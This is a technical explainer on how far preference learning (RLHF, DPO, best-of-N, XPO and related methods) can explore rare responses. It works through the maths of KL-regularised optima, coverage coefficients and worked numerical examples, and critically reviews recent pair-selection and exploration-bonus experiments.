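# How far preference learning can explore when a language model supplies its own candidate responses

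## Preference comparisons, candidate responses and coverage

Preference learning adjusts a language model using judgments of what it writes. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then raises the probability of responses like the preferred ones. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT in 2022. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the basic pipeline as training a model that can follow instructions, collecting preferences and fitting a scoring model to them, then optimising the language model against the scores.

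The two responses in a comparison often come from the model in training, or from its version before preference training. Generating them this way takes few resources and keeps the judgements on the kind of text the model produces. But judges will almost never see a response that the model almost never writes, however good it is. In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying options whose value is still unknown. How much a model can explore with its own candidates depends mostly on how probable good responses were before preference training and how far the training objective lets the model move from that starting point.

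### The probability of a response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A final operation, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The sampler draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

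π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_H−1)

Here H is the number of tokens, and π is the policy, the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses.

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a response gets longer. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a total probability of about seven in ten billion. Any particular long text is therefore improbable, even a good one. When theorists refer to "a response" with a small probability, it often makes more sense to think of a set of texts that share some decisive feature, such as all proofs that begin with a certain substitution. If belonging to the set requires three unusual choices, each with a probability of 1%, and everything else is nearly certain, the set has a probability of about one in a million.

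The vocabulary is finite and responses have a maximum length, so the number of possible responses is finite. It is also combinatorially large, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) note in *The Importance of Online Data*. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible sequences of 100 tokens. That is too many to list, so a training algorithm samples a few responses at a time.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

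Preference training starts from a fixed model, written π_ref, which has usually already learned to answer questions by imitating examples. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which developers sample two responses to each prompt from this model and a human labeller picks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the labeller's judgement make up a comparison. Labellers can also use the five-point and eight-point scales that Lambert describes, which run from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, though developers typically reduce the rating to a binary label before training.

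Preference data can be collected once, before training, or continually as the model changes. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) formalises the online version, in which each round draws two responses from the current policy, obtains a preference label, adds the labelled pair to the dataset and recomputes the policy.

To learn from such labels one needs an assumption about how they arise. Nearly all of the theory uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

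P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%. A reward model is a network that assigns a score to each response, and developers fit it by making the observed choices as likely as possible under this formula. Because only gaps matter, adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. Rafailov and colleagues show that it doesn't change the best policy either. As Song and colleagues note, the formula cannot represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

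### The training objective and its solution

Given a reward, the obvious aim would be to find the policy with the highest average reward. Taken literally, that aim gives poor models. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a reward for safety, whose maximiser tends to decline every question. A reward model is also only accurate on text resembling what the labellers saw. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

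J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Both averages, written E, are over responses drawn from π. The second quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they become more different. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, so a large β keeps the policy close to where it started, while a small β lets it move further to increase reward. The value of β matters only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling both β and every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

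This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Both terms are averages over π, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −β · E[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)))]

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) repairs that and gives a proper distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

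and the objective becomes J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and describes it, aptly, as the base policy under an exponential tilt by the reward.

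Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, solves the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. The Z term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. DPO can therefore treat β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, with no separate reward model, and the target is still π*.

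The tilt has a limit. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and some maximum R_max. Then exp(r(y)/β) is at most exp(R_max/β), and Z is at least 1, because it averages numbers that are all at least 1. Hence

π*(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ exp(R_max/β)

No response can gain more than this factor, however good it is, and the same reasoning in reverse shows that none can lose more. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) state both bounds in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* With R_max = 1, the cap rises from 2.7 at β = 1 to about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 485 million at β = 0.05.

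### Support and coverage

The support of a model is the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. The solution π* multiplies each response's probability under π_ref by a finite factor, so a response outside the support of π_ref is also outside the support of π*. Any policy that gives such a response a probability above zero incurs an infinite divergence penalty in the objective.

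Imperfect training can still put probability on responses the starting model does not cover. Song and colleagues construct a case with three responses, of which the starting model covers only two. A DPO policy that gives both of them slightly too little probability, within the error one would allow in practice, puts the remainder on the third response, and its objective value is then minus infinity. The data contained no evidence in favor of the third response, and this leakage would be a poor way to discover new responses.

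*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting model gives every option some probability, the regularised optimum does too, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The proof guarantees that no option's probability falls to zero at the optimum, but it guarantees much less about behaviour, because a response can have a positive probability so small that no one will ever see it.

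For this reason the theory needs a measure of how thinly the starting model covers what training is aiming at. The usual one is the coverage coefficient, which Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define as the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, of the target policy's probability to the starting model's:

C_cov = max π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

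C_cov equals 1 when the starting model is already the target, and by the bound above it never exceeds exp(R_max/β). Foster and colleagues informally interpret it as the number of responses one must draw from the starting model to get a high reward by chance. More exactly, it is the average number of draws from π_ref needed to obtain one sample from π* if each response y is accepted with a probability proportional to π*(y)/π_ref(y).

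Papers define coverage differently, in ways that matter. Huang and colleagues average the ratio over responses drawn from the target, while Foster and colleagues take the maximum. Song and colleagues distinguish global coverage, which bounds the ratio for every conceivable policy, from local coverage, which bounds it only for policies within a given divergence of the starting model. They prove that DPO and a close relative need global coverage to guarantee a good result, while online RLHF can do so with local coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) defines coverage as the probability mass that a pre-trained model places on high-quality responses, which suits a family of good texts better than a ratio for a single string does. The paper finds that coverage in this sense is both necessary and sufficient for the success of post-training and of Best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps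 the one with the highest score.

### A one-in-a-million response

A small example shows how these quantities interact. Take one prompt. Among the possible responses is a better one, y*, to which the starting model gives a probability p of one in a million. Its reward is 1, and every other response has reward 0. The solution then gives

π*(y*) = p · exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(1/β))

| β | Largest possible gain, exp(1/β) | Probability of y* under the best policy | Coverage coefficient | Shortfall of the starting model on the objective |
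|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.00027% | 2.7 | 0.0000007 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% | 21,600 | 0.002 |
| 0.072 | 1.08 million | 52% | 518,000 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% | 998,000 | 0.31 |

At β = 0.1 the best policy produces y* about once in 46 attempts, and a training run that never found y* would lose only 0.002 on an objective whose rewards run from 0 to 1. At β = 0.05 the best policy produces y* nearly always, and a run that missed it would lose 0.31. The switch happens near β = 0.072, where the factor exp(1/β) reaches a million and cancels the starting probability. Under the developer's objective, finding y* matters below this value but hardly matters well above it. Complaints that preference learning fails to find rare responses should therefore specify β, since some apparent failures to explore are the intended effect of the penalty. Xie and colleagues make this dependence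 explicit by restricting their interest to small β, where the policy has room to move away from its starting point.

The last row also helps in judging the practical importance of the theorem about collapse. At β = 0.05, every response keeps a positive probability, but the responses other than y* have a combined probability of only 0.2%.

At β = 0.1, the coverage coefficient is about 21,600, but it takes a million draws on average to see y*. The numbers differ because the accept-or-reject procedure takes about 21,600 draws to yield one sample from the target, and that sample is y* only 2.2% of the time. At β = 0.05, the target is almost entirely y*, so the coefficient is close to the average number of draws needed to see y*. The averaged coefficient of Huang and colleagues would be about 465 at β = 0.1, so anyone comparing bounds from different papers has to check which coefficient each bound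 uses.

### Zero, rare, or missing from the pool

There are several reasons why y* might never reach a judge, and discussions of exploration often run them together.

If the probability of y* is exactly zero, no number of samples will produce it, and someone has to change the model, change the sampling method or bring the response in from outside. The model itself rarely causes this, because the softmax uses exponentials, which are always positive. Every token therefore gets some probability, and so does every response, since its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Huang and colleagues assume positive probabilities throughout and cite the softmax layer as justification. True zeros mostly come from decoding, the procedure that turns the network's probabilities into text. A length limit excludes every longer response. Top-p sampling, a common setting, keeps the most likely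 next tokens until their probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 95%, and discards the rest. If y* depends on three tokens with a probability of 1% each, its probability is one in a million without this setting. With the setting on, it falls to zero if the leading token has 96% at any of those three points.

More often the probability is positive but too small for the budget. A one-in-a-million response takes a million draws on average to appear, and it takes about 693,000 draws to have an even chance of seeing one and roughly three million to have a 95% chance. A laboratory might accept the expense of generating three million short responses, but not the expense of paying people to read them. It therefore helps to separate the label cost, the number of judgements bought, from the sampling cost, the number of responses generated.

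Or y* might merely be missing from one particular pool. Many methods generate a candidate pool of N responses to a prompt and then choose from it the pair to compare. If the draws are independent, the chance that the pool contains a response of probability p is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance that a pool contains y*, the one-in-a-million response, is about 0.0016% when N = 16 and 0.01% when N = 100. Even if each of 10,000 prompts had its own one-in-a-million response, pools of 16 would contain only 0.16 of them on average. Absence from a pool is still weak evidence that a response is rare. A response with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of pools of 16 and 37% of pools of 100. A larger pool is a sensible remedy in that case, but going from 16 to 100 barely helps with y*. A better rule for choosing pairs would not help when y* is missing, because the rule can only choose responses that are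 in the pool.

### Passive exploration and optimism

The simplest online method compares responses drawn straight from the current policy and does nothing to seek out new ones. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration. In the example, it stalls because every comparison is between two responses of equal reward until y* appears, so the labels are random and change the policy only through noise. With two draws per round, y* first appears after about 500,000 rounds on average, and even then it loses its first comparison 27% of the time. Once y* has won a few comparisons, its probability rises and passive exploration works well enough. The difficulty is in drawing y* for the first time, and Xie and colleagues prove that for some starting models the number of rounds this takes grows exponentially in 1/β.

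The example is harsher than reality in that the learner cannot infer anything about y* from other responses. A real reward model generalises, so if labellers favour careful proofs on a thousand prompts, it may score a careful proof highly on a prompt where it has never seen one. Foster and colleagues model this by describing each response with a list of numerical features and assuming that differences in reward are linear in those features. Comparisons among common responses can then be informative about rare ones, to the extent that they share features.

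Optimism, a standard principle in reinforcement learning, exploits this kind of structure. The learner treats a response whose value is still uncertain as if it were good, and so tries it. It either finds a good response or reduces its uncertainty enough to avoid repeating the mistake. Under suitable assumptions, this greatly reduces the number of labels needed, because they are used on comparisons that can be informative. But an optimistic learner still has to obtain the text of the response it would like to try, and it cannot search through all 10^500 sequences to find it. Foster and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the starting model's coverage sets a lower bound on the number of samples required, even for algorithms that need very few labels.

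## Choosing two responses from a pool of samples

Two experiments by overlapping teams at Google DeepMind measured how many labels can be saved by using a good rule to choose response pairs from a candidate pool. The model that wrote the candidates stayed the same in the 2024 experiment but was updated after every batch of labels in the 2026 one.

### A hundred candidates from a fixed model

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 responses to each prompt from Gemini Nano, a small Google model, and used a selection rule to pick two for comparison. They updated a reward model after each batch of 32 comparisons but never updated Nano.

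The preference labels came from a simulator, a separate reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and fitted to preference data from Anthropic. It scored both responses, converted the difference into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and drew a label at random according to that probability. The labels were noisy enough that two draws for the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time, which is the rate a preference of roughly 75 to 25 would produce.

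The learner's own reward model was a small network that read Nano's internal representation of the text. To estimate uncertainty, the team trained ten such networks from different random starting weights. Such a group is called an ensemble, and its members tend to agree where the labels have settled a question and to differ where they haven't. The experiment compared four selection rules:

- Passive exploration takes two random responses.
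- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with a high predicted reward and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the ensemble.
- Double Thompson sampling picks a random ensemble member and takes its favourite response, then repeats this until it has a different second response.

For the test, Nano generated 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, the reward model selected the one it scored highest, and the simulator compared that with an ordinary Nano response. This best-of-100 selection was a substitute for training the language model. Double Thompson sampling did best, needing about a tenth of the labels to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that it kept using labels on responses already known to be poor, where better estimates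 no longer help to find the best one.

All the curves flattened, but explanations differ. Dwaracherla and colleagues point to the reward model's limited capacity. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, ran a version of the same design, found that it stopped improving once the reward model had converged, and attributed this to the fixed generator. The fixed generator must eventually limit improvement, because even a perfect reward model can do no better than pick the response the simulator rates highest among 100 Nano responses. It is unclear whether the Nano runs reached that limit. In a side test of uncertainty estimates, widening the reward network from 128 to 2,048 units brought no substantial gain, which is some evidence against the capacity explanation. But the network read a frozen representation and trained on only the latest 3,200 comparisons, and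 either of these could have held it back. Dwaracherla and colleagues don't report how well the simulator would have done choosing from the same pools, which would have shown how much further the results could improve.

### Sixteen candidates from a moving model

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) started from an instruction-tuned Gemma model with nine billion parameters. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects from coding to creative writing, and collected one label per prompt. For each prompt in a batch of 64, the current policy wrote 16 responses. They again used infomax to select two of these, now with an ensemble of 100. The simulator that labeled each pair was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. After each batch, they updated both the policy and the reward model they were training.

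In one of the paper's examples of the rule, the prompt asks whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the reward model would learn almost nothing from a label on that pair. The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral.", which differ in substance.

Infomax worked well here even though it lost to double Thompson sampling in 2024. Liu and colleagues' plausible explanation is that when the labels also train the policy, comparing two responses of similarly high quality gives only a weak training signal. In their tests, rules that chose uncertain comparisons improved the policy faster.

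Two features of the policy update affect how far the model can move. The KL penalty pulled the policy towards a running average of its own recent weights, which moved during training. The cap of exp(R_max/β) on any response's gain is therefore relative to a recent version of the policy, and doesn't limit drift from the starting model over a whole run. The team also added a small positive constant to every training signal, because earlier online versions had improved for a while and then collapsed.

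With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Win rates were measured against the starting model on 1,000 held-out prompts, with both models always choosing the most likely next token. The method didn't need more generated text to save labels. The paper's description implies that it sampled about 32 responses per label and offline training sampled about four, or roughly 640,000 against 800,000 in total.

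The paper's headline figure is a 1,000-fold gain, in which a million labels do the work of a billion. That is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each method's win rate with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. For the gain to grow from about 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b has to be roughly twice as large for the new method as for offline training. The offline curve also has to hold at 5,000 times the largest number of labels in the data. And the formula assumes that every method approaches a 100% win rate. If either one levels off earlier, as all the methods did in 2024, the projected ratio could be far too high or far too low.

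The tenfold saving was measured, but with a simulated judge. The newsletter article *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* points out that the whole study depends on one simulator. That simulator follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the assumption behind the reward model is true by construction, whereas it would be only approximately true with human judges.

The sampling method also set a hard limit on which responses could enter the pool. At each position, the sampler kept the five most likely tokens and discarded the rest. Asghari and colleagues did this to get varied responses, and it does give more variety than always taking the most likely token. But a response that needs even one token ranked sixth or lower cannot enter the pool. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this leaves about 10^70 of the 10^500 possible 100-token sequences. Most of the excluded sequences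 are gibberish, but they also include any good response with one sufficiently surprising word. Such a response can enter the pool only if training on labels for other responses moves that word into the top five.

### Separating the moving generator from the selection

The 2026 experiment compared four versions of training, which differ in the source of the labelled responses and in the choice of the pair.

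| Version | Model that writes the labelled responses | Pair that gets the label |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model throughout | Two random samples |
| Periodic | Retrained policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | Two random samples |
| Online, random pair | Current policy, updated every 64 labels | Random two of 16 |
| Online, chosen pair | Current policy, updated every 64 labels | Two of 16 with the most ensemble disagreement |

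Periodic training and online training with a random pair both did better than offline training but worse than online training with a chosen pair. So updating the generator during training and choosing the pair both seem to help.

The comparison between the two online versions isolates the effect of selection fairly well. The version with chosen pairs also had a larger reward network, but Asghari and colleagues found that the larger network didn't help the other methods. The gap between offline training and online training with a random pair is harder to interpret, because the online version differed in more than its fresh responses. It also trained the policy on the highest-scored and lowest-scored of the 16 candidates for each prompt, so it used the pool even though it chose the labelled pair at random, and its training signal included the positive constant. Periodic training is a cleaner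 test of fresh responses, because it repeats the offline procedure with a newer generator. But it first replaces the generator after 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 it is still identical to offline training. These comparisons therefore don't show exactly how much each change contributed to the tenfold saving.

Liu and colleagues separated the effects of training the generator and choosing pairs actively more cleanly, though on a smaller scale, with a one-billion-parameter model and a summarisation task. They varied both and used best-of-N at test time in every version. When the generator learned, active choice beat random choice. Only the version that chose actively from a frozen generator stopped improving. Their method needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as passive online training.

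In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to seven billion parameters and found that selecting pairs gave almost no improvement in win rate over random pairs from the same pool, while each cycle took about 20 times as long. They conclude that the current policy's samples are already varied enough for random choice to work well. Their selection rule first picks the prompts with the most varied responses and then the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward. A large gap means that the model is already confident about the outcome, which is nearly the opposite of ensemble disagreement. Liu and colleagues tried a rule from the same earlier work and found that it helped at one billion parameters but made almost no difference at 6.9 billion, whereas their ensemble rule stayed ahead at every size. The negative result from Oh, Lee and colleagues is therefore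 stronger evidence against their own rule than against selection in general.

In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) drew 20 candidates from the latest policy and collected labels only for prompts on which an ensemble disagreed about the best candidate. The reward model labelled the other prompts. On models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, this method outperformed passive online training at equal label budgets. Some of the advantage may come from the reward model's extra labels rather than from better pairs.

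### How far selection can raise a response

If each draw produces a response with probability p, a pool of N draws contains it with probability at most N · p. Best-of-N therefore raises the probability of any response by at most a factor of N. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses this bound in its proofs. The same argument applies to any rule for choosing from the pool, including infomax and Thompson sampling, and to the chance that a response appears in a labelled pair.

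Most responses gain much less than N. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive the exact probability of each response under best-of-N, as does *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024). When ties and repeated responses are rare, the probability changes by a factor of

N · q^(N−1)

where q is the share of the model's responses that are worse. With N = 16, the very best response gains a factor of nearly 16, but one that is better than 90% of the others gains only 3.3. The break-even point is at about 83%, and a response of median quality falls to 1/2,048 of its former probability. Sessa and colleagues also show that best-of-N solves the penalised training objective exactly if the reward is log q and β is 1/(N − 1). The size of the pool thus does the same job as the KL penalty, with a larger pool allowing a larger departure from the starting model.

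With a fixed generator, this factor is the most that a response's probability can increase. In the 2024 design, the probability of the one-in-a-million response y* could rise to at most one in 10,000, however many labels the team bought. The paper's introduction describes a more ambitious hope, in which a model generates millions or billions of ideas and human feedback identifies the ingenious one. A run of 40,000 labels generated four million candidates, but only 100 for each comparison. Even if every comparison had its own one-in-a-million response, the pools would have contained about four of them in total.

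A generator that is updated between rounds can go further because the gains multiply. Sessa and colleagues note that applying best-of-N to a best-of-N distribution is the same as applying best-of-N² to the original. If the reward model ranks y* first, and the policy learns to imitate best-of-16 exactly and then becomes the generator for the next round, the probability of y* can rise as follows.

| Rounds | Equivalent single pool | Probability of y* |
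|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 16 | 0.0016% |
| 2 | 256 | 0.026% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 0.41% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 65% |

So y* needs at least five rounds to become common. Five is few compared with the more than 3,000 updates that 200,000 labels provide in batches of 64, although one update moves a policy much less than a full round of imitation would.

The table also assumes that the policy imitates the best-of-16 distribution even for responses that have never been drawn, whereas a real training run learns only from the responses it samples. With one pool per round for this prompt, the chance that any of the first three pools contains y* is about 0.4% on the table's figures. Until y* is drawn, any rise in its probability has to come from the model generalising, and the data favour it over other undrawn responses only to the extent that it resembles responses that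 have scored well. The 2026 experiment relied on generalisation throughout, because each training prompt received only one label and the test prompts received none.

Generalisation can be slow or very fast, depending on how the reward is structured. Suppose that y* requires three unusual choices, each with a probability of 1%, and that each choice improves the response on its own. About 38% of pools of 16 then contain a response with at least one of these choices, and best-of-16 selects it. This makes each choice about 13 times as common. If the model learns the three choices separately, it will now combine them about 0.2% of the time, a 2,000-fold rise in the probability of y* in a single round. Exact imitation of best-of-16 would have allowed only a 16-fold rise. But if the choices improve the response only when all three are present, best-of-16 doesn't favour responses with just one or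 two of them, and the probability of y* stays at one in a million until y* happens to be sampled.

Drawing more candidates lets each round explore further, but it also gives the reward model more opportunities to pick a bad response that it overrates. Sriraman and Block show that if a reward model misjudges a share ε of ordinary pairs, the share can grow to N · ε among the responses it selects from a pool of N. An error rate of 1% could become 16% with a pool of 16, and with a pool of 100 the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. They also construct cases in which the target policy gives no response more than M times its starting probability, yet every method that samples from the starting model and scores the results needs roughly M samples, whatever its selection rule and even with a perfect reward model.

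### Better responses outside the pool

Both Google DeepMind experiments measured win rates against the starting model, but neither measured whether better responses lay outside the pool. A win rate can rise because the trained model reliably gives an answer that the starting model gave one time in ten, or because it gives an answer that the starting model would almost never have written.

Asghari and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice problem about walking speed. The model from offline training answered 33.33 km, which wasn't among the options, while the model trained on chosen pairs correctly answered 50 km. The starting model may well have written 50 km in several of its 16 samples. If so, training made the model more reliable at giving an answer it could already produce, which is valuable but isn't a discovery. The team could have tested for discovery by drawing thousands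 of responses to each test prompt from the starting model and having the simulator compare the best of them with the trained model's answer. They would have needed candidates from another source to look for good responses that even thousands of samples would miss.

Other studies of selection leave the same gap. One test in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses the same eight candidates per prompt, all from one fixed model, for every method. This makes the comparison fair, but a better response outside the eight can't affect the result. Singhal and colleagues describe their 20 candidates as a tractable approximation to searching the full space of responses. The approximation is reasonable for common responses, but not for ones as rare as y*.

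## Adding a bonus for unlikely responses

An exploration bonus changes which responses a model writes, rather than selecting among them. Developers add a term to the training objective that moves probability away from responses the model already produces often, so that later pools contain different ones. The case for such bonuses starts from a small problem in which training without one fails.

### A problem with two responses

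Xie and colleagues consider a single prompt with two possible responses. The ordinary response has a reward of ½ and the good one has a reward of 1, so a judge prefers the good one 62% of the time. The starting model writes the good response with probability exp(−1/(8β)), which is about 3.7 in a million at β = 0.01. The learner can choose between two policies, the starting model and the optimum π*, which writes the good response almost every time at β = 0.01.

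Online DPO explores passively and refits the policy after each label. For a comparison in which y⁺ beat y⁻, the DPO loss is

L(π) = −log σ( β · log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β · log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) )

Training begins at the starting model, so both sampled responses are nearly always the ordinary one. When y⁺ and y⁻ are the same text, the two terms cancel and the loss is log 2 for either policy, so the data provide no reason to move to π*. If the learner keeps its current policy when losses are equal, the next round repeats the last one.

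The chance of drawing the good response in any round is at most twice its probability. The response therefore has a roughly 37% chance of never appearing in ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. If it doesn't appear, every policy produced in those rounds is at least 1/8 below the best value of the objective. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds, and the actual shortfall is 0.375. The same argument applies to offline DPO and the versions that collect a large batch of comparisons between updates.

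The number of rounds rises from about 260 at β = 0.02 to 36 billion at β = 0.005 because the construction makes the good response rarer as β gets smaller. With a fixed starting model, the wait for the first draw of the good response doesn't depend on β. A smaller β makes rarer responses worth finding, and passive exploration takes longer to find them.

### Lowering the probability of what the starting model writes

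Xie and colleagues' remedy is exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), which changes online DPO in two ways. It draws one response, y, from the current policy and the other, ỹ, from the starting model. It then chooses the next policy by minimising

α · Σ log π(ỹ) + Σ L(π)

where both sums run over all rounds so far and α is a small positive weight. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls. Minimising the first sum therefore lowers the probability of the responses that the starting model wrote. Since probabilities add up to one, other responses must gain.

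The term looks like a simple push for variety, but it also implements optimism. The identity behind DPO can be rearranged to give

β · log Z = r(ỹ) − β · log(π*(ỹ)/π_ref(ỹ))

and β · log Z is the highest value that the penalised objective can reach. The true reward of ỹ and its probability under the starting model are fixed. A candidate for π* that gives ỹ a lower probability therefore implies that a higher value is attainable, which can only be true if better responses exist elsewhere. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, XPO picks the one that implies the most room for improvement.

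In the two-response problem, the bonus works after one round. The starting model and π* then have the same DPO loss, but their bonus terms differ. At β = 0.01, log π(ỹ) is almost exactly 0 under the starting model and −37.5 under π*. XPO therefore switches to π* for the second round, where it compares the good response with the ordinary one and starts to learn from the labels.

The example also shows why α has to be small. Suppose the rare response had been the worse of the two, losing 62% of its comparisons. The labels would then count against the second policy by about 0.09 per comparison, while the bonus would count in its favour by 37.5 · α. If α were above about 0.0025, the bonus would outweigh the labels, and training would keep favouring the worse response no matter how many labels were collected.

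### What the guarantee assumes

Leaving out constants, Xie and colleagues prove that after T comparisons the best policy XPO has produced falls short of π* by at most

(V_max + R_max) · exp(2 · R_max) · √( C · log(|Π| · T/δ) · log²T / T )

with probability 1 − δ. Here |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and V_max limits how far any of them departs from the starting model, as measured by β · |log(π(y)/π_ref(y))|. The expression contains neither exp(1/β) nor the starting model's coverage coefficient. That is the main promise of XPO: the label cost can be low even when the starting model hardly ever writes the good response.

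The coverability coefficient, C, replaces the coverage coefficient, which measures how well the starting model covers the target policy. C measures how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover every policy in the class. For a single prompt, C is the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives to that response. In the two-response problem, C is at most 2. If the class held a thousand policies, each concentrated on a different rare response, C would be about a thousand, and XPO might have to try those responses one after another.

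The guarantee is therefore useful when the alternatives to the starting model are few or closely related. If the class contained, for every possible response, a policy that always produced it, C would equal the number of possible responses. With 10^500 possible responses, the bound would be too large to be useful. Real language models lie between these extremes, and nobody has measured C for one.

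The proof also requires that the class contain π* and that the learner find the exact minimum of the XPO objective in each round, which is hard to compute. The limit V_max means that every policy in the class gives positive probability to the same responses as the starting model. The theorem therefore covers only responses that are possible but very rare under that model, although Xie and colleagues describe XPO as exploring outside its support. The bonus can bring training to π* sooner, but it doesn't move the optimum, so the cap on any response's gain still applies.

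The XPO experiment was a weaker test than the theory calls for. Xie and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges chat responses, XPO scored 29.4 and DPO without a bonus scored 27.3. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed could shift a win rate by three or four points, so these gaps could be noise. The runs also drew both responses from the current policy instead of drawing one from the starting model, and α was 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third.

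### When the bonus cancels out

SELM (self-exploring language models) and VPO (value-incentivised preference optimisation) are similar to XPO and appeared at almost the same time. When fitting the reward model, both add a bonus that favours rewards under which the best policy would reach a high objective value, with a weight κ that sets the size of the bonus.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that this bonus, as they formulate it, has no effect. For a reward r, the bonus is β · log Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Now substitute the DPO expression for the reward, r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The exponential becomes π(y)/π_ref(y), so

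Z = Σ π_ref(y) · π(y)/π_ref(y) = Σ π(y) = 1

and β · log Z = 0. The bonus is zero for every policy, and what remains is ordinary DPO.

The cancellation occurs because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 5 to every reward for a prompt raises β · log Z by 5 and changes nothing else. Raising all rewards together can therefore make the bonus arbitrarily large without favouring one response over another.

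This also suggests a repair, which is to fix the constant. If the bonus subtracts the average reward over some set of calibration responses, raising all rewards together no longer gains anything. The same substitution then gives

β · log Z − E[r(y)] = −β · E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

where both averages are over the calibration responses. Maximising this lowers their probability. If they come from the starting model, the result is the XPO term.

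The implemented methods do something of this kind, and Li and colleagues concede that they work in practice. SELM subtracts the reward of a response generated by the starting model. VPO assumes a calibration distribution with an average reward of zero, but its implementation uses rejected responses instead. XPO derives its term differently, and the cancellation doesn't affect that derivation. Li and colleagues present these as adaptations and approximations that make up for a faulty theory, and they object that VPO's rejected responses don't have an average reward of zero.

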